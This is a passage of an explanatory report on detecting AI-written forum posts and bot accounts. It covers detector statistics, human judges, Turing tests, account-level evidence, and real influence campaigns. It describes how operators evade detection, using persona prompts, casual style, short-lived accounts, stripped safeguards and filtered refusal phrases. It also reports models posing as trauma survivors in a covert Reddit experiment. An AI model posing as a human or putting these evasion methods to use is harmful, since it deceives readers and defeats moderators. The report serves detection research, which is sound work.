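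Ibrahim and Zaki tested two word-probability detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, on Reddit posts and comments. Four models wrote posts to fit real titles and comments replying to real posts, much as someone might by pasting a question into a chatbot. Fast-DetectGPT had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.97 on the posts. On the comments, its AUC was 0.79 for GPT-4o but 0.55 to 0.66 for the other three models. Binoculars did better, with AUCs of 0.94 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4, but 0.70 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in 2026.

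The comments were hard to detect even though the experiment didn't depend on imitating particular users. This may be because a reply takes many of its words from the post it answers. "Filter" and "pump" are predictable in a thread about a dishwasher, but less predictable to a detector that processes only the reply. A short comment from an ordinary chatbot can be close to undetectable for such a detector, even without a persona or an uncensored model.

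### From balanced tests to real feeds

Most of these tests used roughly equal numbers of human and machine texts, but a real forum may contain few bots. The share of flagged comments that really come from bots is:

share correct = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

Here b is the share of comments that bots write, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate. In a balanced test, where b is 0.5, a classifier that has 85% accuracy and makes both kinds of error equally often is correct for 85% of the texts it flags. If bots write only 2% of comments, it is correct for about 10% of them. Pangram's figures for short Amazon reviews are much better, but even with a detection rate of 98.5% and a false positive rate of 1.9%, only about half of the flagged comments would come from bots at the same 2% share.

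The AUC can hide this problem, because it gives as much weight to high false positive rates as to low ones. Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025), in *Beyond Easy Wins*, propose averaging the detection rate with weights that halve for every 5 percentage points of false positives. They then multiply the result by a stability score:

stability = 2^(−10σ)

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the false positive rate across models or kinds of writing when the best threshold is used for each. A σ of 10 percentage points, for example, halves the detector's score. The measure penalises this variation because a forum has to choose a threshold before it knows which model wrote a comment, or whether any model did.

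The audit by Jabarian and Imas shows how much the threshold can matter. When they chose the best threshold for each kind of text, Originality.ai missed less than 5% of the machine-written passages in every category. With a single threshold of 0.5, it missed 3% of Gemini's passages but 37% of Claude Opus 4's.

Researchers who study real feeds often deal with these problems by leaving out the hardest texts. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) analysed about nine million Reddit comments, but these averaged 387 tokens, and it used a high threshold to avoid false positives. Ibrahim and Zaki excluded texts under 200 characters, which removed more than half of the comments in the advice forums they studied and nearly three quarters of those in hobby forums. This cutoff would also have excluded the casual dishwasher reply, which is 164 characters long.

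Ibrahim and Zaki also avoided judging individual texts by comparing how average scores changed in different groups of forums, which cancelled out any constant bias in the detector. This method can show whether machine-written text is increasing more in one group than in another, but moderators can't use it to decide which comments to remove.

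## Whether human readers notice

The fourth premise holds better for people than for software. Most readers judge a text largely by its style, and a persona instruction can lead them to mistake a model for a person. People who use language models every day are much better at spotting model-written text and look at more than style, although researchers have tested them on articles rather than comments. Forum readers usually aren't wondering whether a model wrote a comment.

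### Readers nobody has asked

In most detection experiments, participants know that a machine may have written what they are reading. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) tested what happens without that warning. They asked 647 people in the United States to imagine receiving an email and to give their impression of the sender. Some participants were told that the sender had written the email, some that AI had generated it, and some that either was possible. The rest were told nothing about its origin.

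Participants thought much worse of senders they knew had used AI. But those who learned nothing rated the sender practically as highly as those who knew that a person had written the email. Zhu and Molnar describe an uncertain reader's impression as a weighted average:

impression = (1 − p) × H + p × A

H is the rating for a known human writer, A is the rating for a known AI user, and p is the probability the reader assigns to AI use. If H is 6 and A is 4, a reader who thinks there is a 25% chance of AI use should give a rating of 5.5. The uninformed participants' ratings were so close to H that their p must have been near zero, even though 46% of the sample had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

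The emails were hypothetical, and people may have become more suspicious since. Some readers do bring up AI authorship unprompted. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 Amazon reviews that gave bestselling books one to three stars. Although these reviewers were dissatisfied and had a whole book to judge, only 4.4% of the reviews clearly suggested that AI had written it. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI but below 6% in every other category. To learn what readers notice in a real forum, researchers would have to deceive them, as some did in a covert persuasion experiment on Reddit.

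### Choosing between a person and a model

Readers have a better chance of spotting the machine when they know that one of two writers is a machine and can question both, as in the three-party Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this test with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person.

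In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions were to play a detailed character. With the same kind of instructions, they picked Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, 56% of the time. When the instructions said only that the model was taking part in a Turing test, the rates fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama. Judges picked two weaker systems, GPT-4o and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, 21% and 23% of the time. The persona instructions made a large difference even though neither GPT-4.5 nor Llama was an uncensored model.

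Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, rather than the roughly 50% expected if its messages were indistinguishable from people's. The messages must therefore have differed in ways that the judges noticed but misread. Llama's rate of 56% was not statistically different from an even split.

In *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026), most judges made small talk about daily activities, opinions and feelings. They tended to take typos, gaps in knowledge and a direct, informal manner as signs of a person, and a persona instruction can produce all three.

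Longer conversations didn't help much. Jones and Bergen's journal version of the study, published in May 2026, added a replication with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations. GPT-5 won 59% of the time and Llama again won 56%, while ELIZA's rate dropped to 17%. Shared knowledge may help a little more. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* notes that the students did slightly better than the online participants, possibly because they could ask each other about campus life. Regulars on a small forum may have a similar advantage over strangers.

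Other tests give less extreme results. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model playing a persona. Players correctly identified their partner as human or AI in 68% of all games and in 60% of games with a model. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review covering text, images and voices, reports an average accuracy of 58%, with the lowest accuracy for text.

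### Casual language as a false sign of a person

*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), a Finnish replication, shows how judges go wrong. The researchers expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish because the language is less common in training data than English and differs greatly between formal and everyday use. They had the model write its own persona instruction so that its success wouldn't depend on a researcher's skill. In each of 36 games, a judge sent questions to a person and the model, compared the two answers and gave a reason for each choice.

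Only 17 of the 36 final verdicts were correct, while 16 were wrong and 3 undecided. To compare the judges' strategies, the researchers scored the verdicts after each question:

score = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A score of 1 means every verdict was correct, and 0 is what guessing would give.

| Main basis for the verdict | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Personal memories, tastes and feelings | 73 | 0.14 |
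| Language | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known abilities and limits of models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical surroundings and experience | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on language did worse than chance. In 23 cases they cited colloquial Finnish as evidence that a player was human, and they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. One judge asked what advice each player would give their ten-year-old self. One answer recommended buying Bitcoin at 18, and the other, in casual Finnish with a missing comma, advised not worrying about what others think. The judge picked the casual answer as the human one because of its style, but the model had written it.

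The experiment was small, and the model had an advantage because the software told it how long the person's answer was. Still, the result fits what Jones and Bergen's judges looked for. If people believe that models can't write casually, they will treat casual writing as evidence of a human author, so a model told to write that way is more likely to fool them. Judges may learn from this mistake. Segersven and Henttonen argue that the outcome of a Turing test depends partly on how well judges know what current models can do.

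### Posts that a model has reworked

Many posts on social networks are written partly by people and partly by machines. For *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma3:4b, a small open-weight model, rework six LinkedIn posts from before 2020. Each model was given four different instructions. Each of the 214 participants saw one original post and three altered ones.

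Participants first rated how trustworthy and transparent the posts seemed, without any mention of AI. Altered and original posts scored almost the same. The researchers then asked whether a person had written each post without AI. Participants recognised 67.3% of the human posts but 43.0% of the altered ones, and when in doubt they tended to assume that a person had written the post.

Joos and colleagues describe participants' overall accuracy of 49.1% as near chance. That is a little harsh, because the figure counts "don't know" as a mistake and three quarters of the posts were altered. Participants attributed 43.0% of the altered posts to AI but only 22.4% of the human ones, so they noticed some difference. Excluding "don't know" answers, they correctly classified 50% of the altered posts and 75% of the human ones. The average of these two rates, 62.5%, is close to the 61.2% that Dawkins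 and colleagues found for GPT-4o's casual tweets.

Participants recognised 48.9% of the posts that Claude had altered but only 37.2% of those that Gemma had altered. Joos and colleagues suggest that Claude's writing is more polished and therefore more recognisably "AI-sounding". So readers may be less likely to notice text from a small open-weight model, even though software usually detects smaller models' messages more easily. Participants also rated Gemma's posts as less trustworthy than Claude's.

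Asking the models not to sound like AI did not make the posts harder to recognise as AI. Participants identified 44.6% of these posts, compared with 41.1% when the models were asked only to make a post fit LinkedIn and 38.7% when they were asked only to refine it. With about 160 judgements for each instruction, these differences could be due to chance.

These posts were altered by AI, but most of the ideas came from a person, which probably left readers with fewer clues than a wholly generated post would. LinkedIn posts are also often polished to begin with, so the assistant register stands out less than it would in a casual forum. On the other hand, the researchers point out that readers of a real feed aren't asked to judge authorship, so they would probably notice even fewer altered posts.

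### Readers who use the models every day

Some readers are far better than others at spotting machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid readers to judge English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and models wrote the other half to match their titles and lengths. On the first 60 articles, four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 56.7% of the machine-written texts but wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. They still rated their confidence at 4.03 on a five-point scale. Five readers who often used the models for writing caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged about 3%.

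The five experienced readers judged 300 articles in all, half by people and half by several models, and their majority vote was wrong only once. A vote can do much better than its members if they make different mistakes. If each of five readers is right with probability p, independently of the others, then:

P(majority right) = Σ C(5, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁻ᵏ, for k = 3, 4 and 5

C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose which k readers are right. When p is 92.7%, a majority vote catches 99.7% of machine-written texts. When p is 56.7%, it catches only 62%, so voting helps little when readers are close to guessing.

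The experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, including words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". They mentioned sentence structure, such as lists of exactly three things, in 36%. They also noticed that the articles contained safe, unsurprising ideas, quotations that all sounded alike, and overlong explanations. A casual tone doesn't remove these features. Even when the researchers told a model to avoid the clues the readers had listed, the readers' majority vote was right about all 60 articles.

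One of the five experienced readers relied on tone, taking contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. This reader caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model that often used both. The other four caught at least 90%.

The study by Russell and colleagues shows that people can learn to recognise machine text without formal training, and that average results from the general public understate what the best readers can do. It doesn't show that frequent users can spot bots on a forum. Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts, and a 38-word comment has no quotations to compare and little structure to examine. They also picked four of the five experienced readers because their backgrounds resembled that of the first, who had done almost perfectly.

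### Missing a bot and accusing a person

Like detectors, readers can miss a bot or mistake a person for one. On the forum with 10,000 comments, 200 of them from bots, readers with the LinkedIn participants' error rates would identify 86 bot comments and attribute about 2,200 human comments to AI. With the experienced readers' error rates on articles, they would identify about 185 bot comments and attribute about 320 human comments to AI. Real readers accuse far less often because they don't judge every comment.

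Groups also mistake real media for AI-generated media and vice versa. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examined a Reddit community that tries to identify AI-generated media, most of which is not text. Its members wrongly flagged 55 of 166 real items and missed 24 of 119 AI-generated ones. People who join a community to look for AI-generated media may be too quick to flag real items.

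The signs that people look for also contradict each other. For *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) surveyed students in Vermont and collected 11,882 cases in which Wikipedia editors had flagged a page as containing AI-generated text. Students associated AI with neutral, unemotional writing, while editors associated it with enthusiasm and promotion. Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that people often react to writing that doesn't suit its setting, which is why they so often call it "too" detailed or "overly" formal. On a casual forum, a bot with a suitable persona instruction can therefore stand out less than a person who writes formally.

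Readers can suspect people writing in a second language of using AI for opposite reasons. Some students took flawless grammar as a sign of AI, while others took odd grammar and strange wording as signs. Someone who learned English from textbooks may write in a way that is both unusually correct and oddly worded, and so look suspicious to both groups. The inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study treated uncommon words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, which led them to wrongly flag many human articles. Neither study measured how often readers accuse second-language writers.

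Checking a suspicion with software may not protect these writers, because detectors can be biased against them too. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a test in which the accuracy of 14 detectors on human writing fell from 96% to 76% when the text had been machine-translated into English. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) found that an early OpenAI detector was more likely to flag posts from Reddit forums about autism than posts from other forums.

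People can also use an accusation to win an argument. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) calls "you're a bot" a staple of online argument. Some of the Vermont students read an example in which one person replied to another's opinion with "this feels very chatgpt", and took it as an attempt to dismiss the opinion. One wrote that such a remark "shuts down the ability to bring genuine concerns up".

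Writers accused of using AI have difficulty responding, particularly if the accuser gives no specific reason. On Wikipedia, the share of stated reasons that mentioned a feature of the text fell from about 80% in December 2025 to under 20% in September 2026. Many editors now just link to a noticeboard for suspected AI text, so a wrongly accused writer doesn't know which sentences to defend.

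## Why an account is easier to detect than a single post

An account is usually easier to detect than a single post. A detector that does only somewhat better than guessing on one comment can become accurate over twenty, because weak evidence adds up. An account also provides evidence besides its prose, such as when it posts and which accounts it interacts with. However, combining evidence across posts helps little when an account has only a few, and it can lead a detector to wrongly flag a person who happens to write like a model.

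### What "undetectable" has to specify

In the looser sense, a bot is undetectable to an observer if no method they could use on the evidence they can see would catch a useful share of such bots at a tolerable false positive rate. The same bot may be undetectable to a reader who sees one comment but obvious to a platform that can check which other accounts log in from the same address.

There is a limit to what any observer can do with given evidence. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, express it as:

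detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently people and bots write:

TV = ½ Σ |P(x | person) − P(x | bot)|

The sum runs over all texts x that either might post. Suppose people answer the dishwasher question with "same here" 50% of the time, "which brand?" 30% and "clean the filter" 20%, while a bot's shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. TV is then ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1), or 0.1. Flagging every "clean the filter" catches 30% of the bot's replies and 20% of people's, a gap of 10 percentage points, and no other rule gives a larger gap.

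A bot is undetectable in the strict sense only if TV is 0. Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?* that the limit on detection comes from the evidence, not the software, so it changes when an observer gets more evidence. People also write differently from one another, so a bot may be easy to distinguish from some people and hard to distinguish from others.

"Undetectable" is a much stronger claim than "not yet detected". A bot may have gone unnoticed because nobody looked or because the tools were poor. Comments often stay online for years, so people can test them again with better tools. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested whether 72 language models could tell if a human or an AI had written the prose of 860 documents. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Claude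 Fable 5.2, from late 2026, was right 94% of the time.

A single text may be enough for detection if it is long. In a larger test by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully machine-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. But the documents were mostly essays, news, fiction and academic writing, and averaged 751 words. An account would need about twenty comments as short as the casual dishwasher reply to reach that length.

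### Adding up flags

Suppose a detector flags 40% of a bot's posts and 5% of a person's, and 1 account in 100 is a bot. If the detector flags a single post, the chance that a bot wrote it is only about 7%, because bots are rare.

If the observer can see n posts and the detector flags k of them, the evidence multiplies:

odds of a bot = (1/99) × (0.40/0.05)ᵏ × (0.60/0.95)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Each flagged post multiplies the odds by 8, and each unflagged post reduces them by about a third. The table shows the result for an account with twenty posts.

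| Flagged posts out of 20 | Chance that the account is a bot |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 6 | 81% |
| 8 | 99.9% |

Suppose a forum has 10,000 accounts, 100 of them bots, and its moderators suspect any account with at least six flags. They would catch about 87 bots and wrongly suspect about 3 people. If they judged each account by one post, they would catch 40 bots and wrongly suspect 495 people.

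Chakraborty and colleagues use a Twitter account to illustrate why detection gets easier with more text. If TV is 0.1 for a single post, even the best possible detector has an AUC of only about 0.6. As posts accumulate, the AUC approaches 1, provided that bots' writing differs at all from people's. The number of posts needed grows with 1/TV², so observers need about four times as many if the difference is halved.

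### What breaks the sum

This arithmetic assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent from post to post, but people's habits and interests carry over between posts. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 named the right username 31% of the time when given a single recent Reddit comment and no list of candidates.

If a detector mistakes someone's usual style for a model's, it will do so repeatedly. Suppose 99 of the 9,900 people on the forum write in a style that the detector flags 40% of the time, the same rate as for bots. The average false positive rate barely changes, but the six-flag rule now wrongly puts about 87 of them under suspicion, as many as the bots it catches. Checking a hundred posts per account wouldn't help, because these people would still collect flags at the same rate as the bots.

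Second-language writers have faced this risk. Schnell describes an experiment by Liang and colleagues that tested seven detectors from 2023 on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated, and all seven flagged the same 18. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%.

With a good detector, false flags can be close to random. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports that GPTZero, at its least cautious setting, wrongly flagged 1.4% of essays from 2020 and at least one essay from 6.4% of applicants, each of whom submitted at least five. Random errors would have affected about 6.8% of applicants with five essays, so GPTZero can't have flagged many applicants repeatedly. If one flag is enough for an accusation, people who write more face a greater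 risk, but requiring a high share of their texts to be flagged usually protects them.

Operators can also limit the evidence by keeping accounts short-lived. If an account has three posts and the detector flags them all, there is an 84% chance that it is a bot, but only about 6% of bots with three posts would have all three flagged. Real newcomers also have short histories, so moderators can't treat a short history as proof that an account is a bot.

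### Imitations of real users in 17 languages

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues tested how well both single messages and whole accounts can be detected. They collected messages by 6,326 people from 20 Reddit forums and 16 Telegram channels, in 17 languages. A language model wrote a description of each person based on their earlier messages. Then a small Gemma and a much larger Qwen, both open-weight but not uncensored, used the description to reply in that person's place. Some of the replies also drew on what the person had written in similar threads.

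The researchers trained several detectors on the imitations and compared them with existing ones. They also tested all the detectors on fox8, a network of real Twitter bots from 2023 that none had seen in training. They scored each account by averaging the scores of its messages. The table shows AUCs.

| Detector | Imitated messages | fox8 messages | fox8 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
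| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| OSM-Det, trained on other AI text | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Linguistic features, trained on the imitations | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| mBERT, trained on the imitations | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on the imitations | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

Every detector did better on accounts than on single messages from the same bots. OSM-Det, for example, was not much better than guessing on one message but fairly good on an account. The mBERT detector reached an AUC of about 0.97 with 20 messages per account. If scores follow a bell curve and messages are independent, 20 messages with an AUC of 0.72 each should give about 0.995, and about ten should give 0.97. This suggests that messages from the same account partly repeat the same evidence but still add a lot.

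The trained detectors could often identify the imitations, even from short messages. XLM-RoBERTa had an AUC of 0.92 on messages of up to 50 characters and 0.99 on those over 150. It did well in every language except Chinese, where its AUC was 0.73. Part of this success may come from simple differences, such as people including links far more often than the models did.

The near-perfect result for accounts probably overstates how well the detectors would do today. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that the fox8 bots date from before current models and had revealed themselves as bots, which made them relatively easy to spot. The human accounts also differed from the bots in ways unrelated to authorship. Their tweets were years older, and the bots mostly promoted cryptocurrency.

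Even an AUC of 0.99 would not justify automatic bans, because on a forum with few bots, many flagged accounts could belong to people. Trokhymovych and colleagues say a person should review each case before a platform punishes an account.

### How the fox8 bots came to light

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found these bots because their operator had been careless. They searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. The search returned 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts, but in a sample of 100 accounts, about three quarters seemed to belong to people quoting ChatGPT. Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites. The researchers searched for those links and found 1,140 accounts, which they named after one of the sites, fox8.news.

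The accounts had posted 1,205 tweets that revealed they were using a language model. In 81% of these, the model refused to write something harmful, and in another 4% it refused other forbidden requests, such as for investment advice. An uncensored model would seldom post such refusals, so using one would remove the clue that started this investigation. But 12% of the tweets came from requests the model was unable to fulfil, such as looking up a tweet, and an uncensored model could still post messages like these. Yang and Menczer expected future operators to filter out revealing phrases or switch to models without safeguards.

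Other methods available in 2023 did badly. Botometer, a tool that scored Twitter accounts on more than 1,000 features, recognised almost none of the bots. A text classifier from OpenAI gave the bots an average score of 57.7 out of 100 and the human accounts 48.6. But the averages for human accounts varied much more, with a standard deviation of 9.7 compared with 2.6 for the bots, so many people scored higher than a typical bot.

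The classifier then failed in a field test. Yang and Menczer applied it to 1,986 random accounts, and it labelled 815 as bots. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the false alarms were accounts with one or two very short tweets, such as "thank you" or "amen".

The text classifiers available in 2023 failed to detect these bots, but three years later the mBERT detector distinguished the same bots from people almost perfectly. The bots' text already contained signs of automation that the earlier classifiers missed.

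### Evidence outside the text

Posting times can expose a bot even if its writing is convincing. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) notes that automated accounts tend to post evenly around the clock, while people post in bursts and mostly when awake. Normalised entropy, one measure of evenness, is 1 for an account that posts equally often in all 24 hours and about 0.65 for one that spreads its posts evenly over only eight.

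The gaps between an account's posts are also informative. Dividing their standard deviation by their average measures how irregular they are. The result is 0 for an account that posts exactly once an hour, and about 2 for one with four gaps of two minutes and one of 24 hours. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used this kind of measure on a social network for AI agents to separate agents that people were prompting from those running on their own. After a 44-hour shutdown, agents that needed a person to log them in again returned on a different schedule from the rest. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Timing was practically unrelated to clues in the content, so it added new evidence.

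An account's behaviour can also change too little or too much. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne et al., 2026) represents each account's posts, replies and reshares as a string of symbols and compares sections of the string. People's behaviour changed moderately over time, whereas bots either repeated themselves or changed abruptly, perhaps because someone had given them a new purpose. The fox8 bots mixed posts, replies and reshares about as steadily as people did, but their use of content such as links and hashtags changed more.

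Very active people can resemble bots on such measures. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that many tests overstate how well bot detection works because they compare bots with randomly chosen users. It recommends comparing bots with people who post just as often.

Operators who run many accounts leave further evidence because the accounts have to work together. Each fox8 account followed about 13 others in the network. Any two were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group that had also discussed AI. The three websites they promoted shared an IP address and were registered within two days of each other. None of this evidence depends on how the accounts write, so neither an uncensored model nor a persona instruction would hide it.

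In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how well such signals work against campaigns written by a language model. They added invented campaigns to real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels, so they knew which channels to look for. A search for identical posts found every campaign that copied its text, but did no better than chance when each channel worded the message differently. Shared links and synchronised posting also revealed campaigns only when the campaigns used them.

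Comparing the meaning of posts was more robust. It found every campaign that repeated its message often, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. Campaigns that repeated their message less often were much harder to find. The AUC was still 0.87 to 0.94, but on average at most one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

Looking harder for quiet campaigns would lead to many false accusations. To catch 80% of the channels in the campaign that was hardest to detect, Antonakaki and Ioannidis would have had to flag 16.6% of ordinary channels. The errors affected 30% of channels devoted to alternative views of geopolitics but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones. Channels that relay the same sources look coordinated even when they aren't. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out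 that not all coordination is manipulation.

This kind of evidence could become weaker on real platforms if many people let models write their posts. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis had a model write the posts of all the channels in a simulated Telegram, ordinary channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as real ones do, and every detection method failed. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) also warns that groups of AI agents could adapt to human social behaviour, although this is a forecast.

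Detection also depends on how observers combine this evidence. An average detector score can hide an account that posts a few obviously machine-written tweets among many ordinary ones, so *TRACE-Bot* (2026) also records the spread of the account's scores, the highest and lowest, and the share above a threshold. Asking a chatbot to judge the whole account is simpler but less reliable. In the *MAG-Bot* (2026) experiments, a single language model reviewing an account's profile and posts often gave too much weight to a coherent persona and too little to small signs that added up.

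## Recorded uses in online discussion

Operators have used uncensored open-weight models in real online political campaigns since at least 2024. Every campaign described here was eventually discovered, though some ran for months first. Comments from fake accounts mostly attracted little attention, but planted news stories sometimes spread widely. Undiscovered campaigns may have done better.

### Uncensored copies of Llama 3

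The case closest to the argument is a network of political accounts on X. *Digital Yard Signs* (2024), by Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, identified at least 686 accounts that had posted more than 130,000 times that year, largely in support of Republican candidates in American elections. The operators first used OpenAI's models, then switched to a version of Llama 3 from the uncensored Dolphin family, which Tuck and Verma also tested.

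An uncensored model evidently suited these operators, but it did not keep the network hidden. The report does not show that the accounts changed anyone's vote. Its title compares them to yard signs, which suggests that they displayed support for a candidate more than they argued for one.

*CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, reports that CopyCop, a Russian network that runs fake news sites, had set up at least 200 new sites since March of that year. The network was producing articles with uncensored versions of Llama 3 that it ran itself, outside any AI company's control. Recorded Future was still able to link the sites to one another.

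### The experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The users did not know they were part of an experiment. The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, none of them an uncensored version. In some comments, the models posed as a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

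Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. Comments tailored to the user's apparent age, gender and politics did best, earning deltas about 18% of the time, compared with about 3% for human comments. No other case offers such direct evidence of persuasion on a real forum. However, the human figure was a background rate, not a matched control group, and people may have put little effort into many of their comments.

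The researchers wrote that no user had raised concerns about AI authorship during the experiment, but Reddit said that it had detected many of the bot accounts.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. The moderators, whose rules forbid undisclosed AI comments, made it public in April 2025 and complained to the university. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm and that the public needed to know how persuasive such accounts could be. The moderators answered that nobody had agreed to take part. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish the results.

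### Agents on Chinese open-weight models

The most ambitious known campaigns became public in September 2026. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, described operations by Chinese and Iranian state-backed groups and two private Israeli companies. The operators used Chinese open-weight models to build agents, programs that can operate other software and complete tasks on their own. Hundreds of these agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, then posted false claims about politics and current events. American officials told the newspaper that this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

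The officials said that in most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from creating a fake account or manipulating a discussion. The operators may have altered the models' weights or only removed a separate filter. The officials were describing which tasks the agents would carry out, not how human their posts sounded.

Frenkel and colleagues report that the campaigns were crude but caught the attention of American intelligence agencies, technology companies and security experts, who then traced the groups behind them. Kyle Crichton, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the newspaper that agents can "blend in and look more like a human user", according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). Both assessments may be right, since an account can look plausible to the people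 who see it even if the network around it is clumsy.

#### The Iranian accounts

The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans living in major cities. They spread popular memes and anti-Republican views, and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. They were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers.

Meta had probably disclosed the same network in its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), three weeks before the newspaper's investigation. Axios's *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that the company removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts run from Iran. *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026), from the campaign group Combat Antisemitism Movement, adds that about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The network's operators posed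 as activists, students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta.

If this is the same campaign, 35 accounts on Meta's platforms were enough to gain a sizeable following. Meta also described a smaller role for AI than the officials did, saying that the operators used it to create some of the content, including memes. Memes contain few words, so much of this campaign's output would have given a text detector very little to analyse.

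A follower count is weak evidence of influence, because followers may be fake or ignore an account's posts. Meta removed a larger Iranian network of about 300 accounts and pages in late 2025. The Record reports that about 41,000 accounts followed the network's Instagram personas but that real users hardly engaged with them. Meta found the network through its accounts' coordinated behaviour and links to earlier Iranian operations.

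#### IntelEye

One of the two Israeli campaigns came from IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded in 2023 by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group. An American security official told Frenkel and colleagues that IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. The accounts replied to posts about Israel's upcoming national elections, with some content supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some opposing him.

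IntelEye disputes that this was an influence campaign. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said the company had used DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, for "defensive research and testing", to learn how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and to improve detection. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of his account, the company bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave them to agents, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, and Sellek said they were not very successful.

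Posting on both sides of an election fits the company's explanation, because testing whether agents can attract engagement doesn't require a consistent political message. It would also fit trying to inflame an argument or make the accounts look like a normal mix of voters. Even if the work was research, people discussing a real election read or replied to comments from accounts they had no reason to think were automated, as had happened on r/changemyview.

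Sellek's account of the weak results also needs some caution, because a company accused of manipulating an election has a reason to play down its effect. Still, nine in ten accounts failed, which suggests that keeping fake accounts running was a serious obstacle for IntelEye, regardless of how well the model wrote. If platforms blocked those accounts, they did so before many of the agents could write anything.

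### Operators who stayed on hosted models

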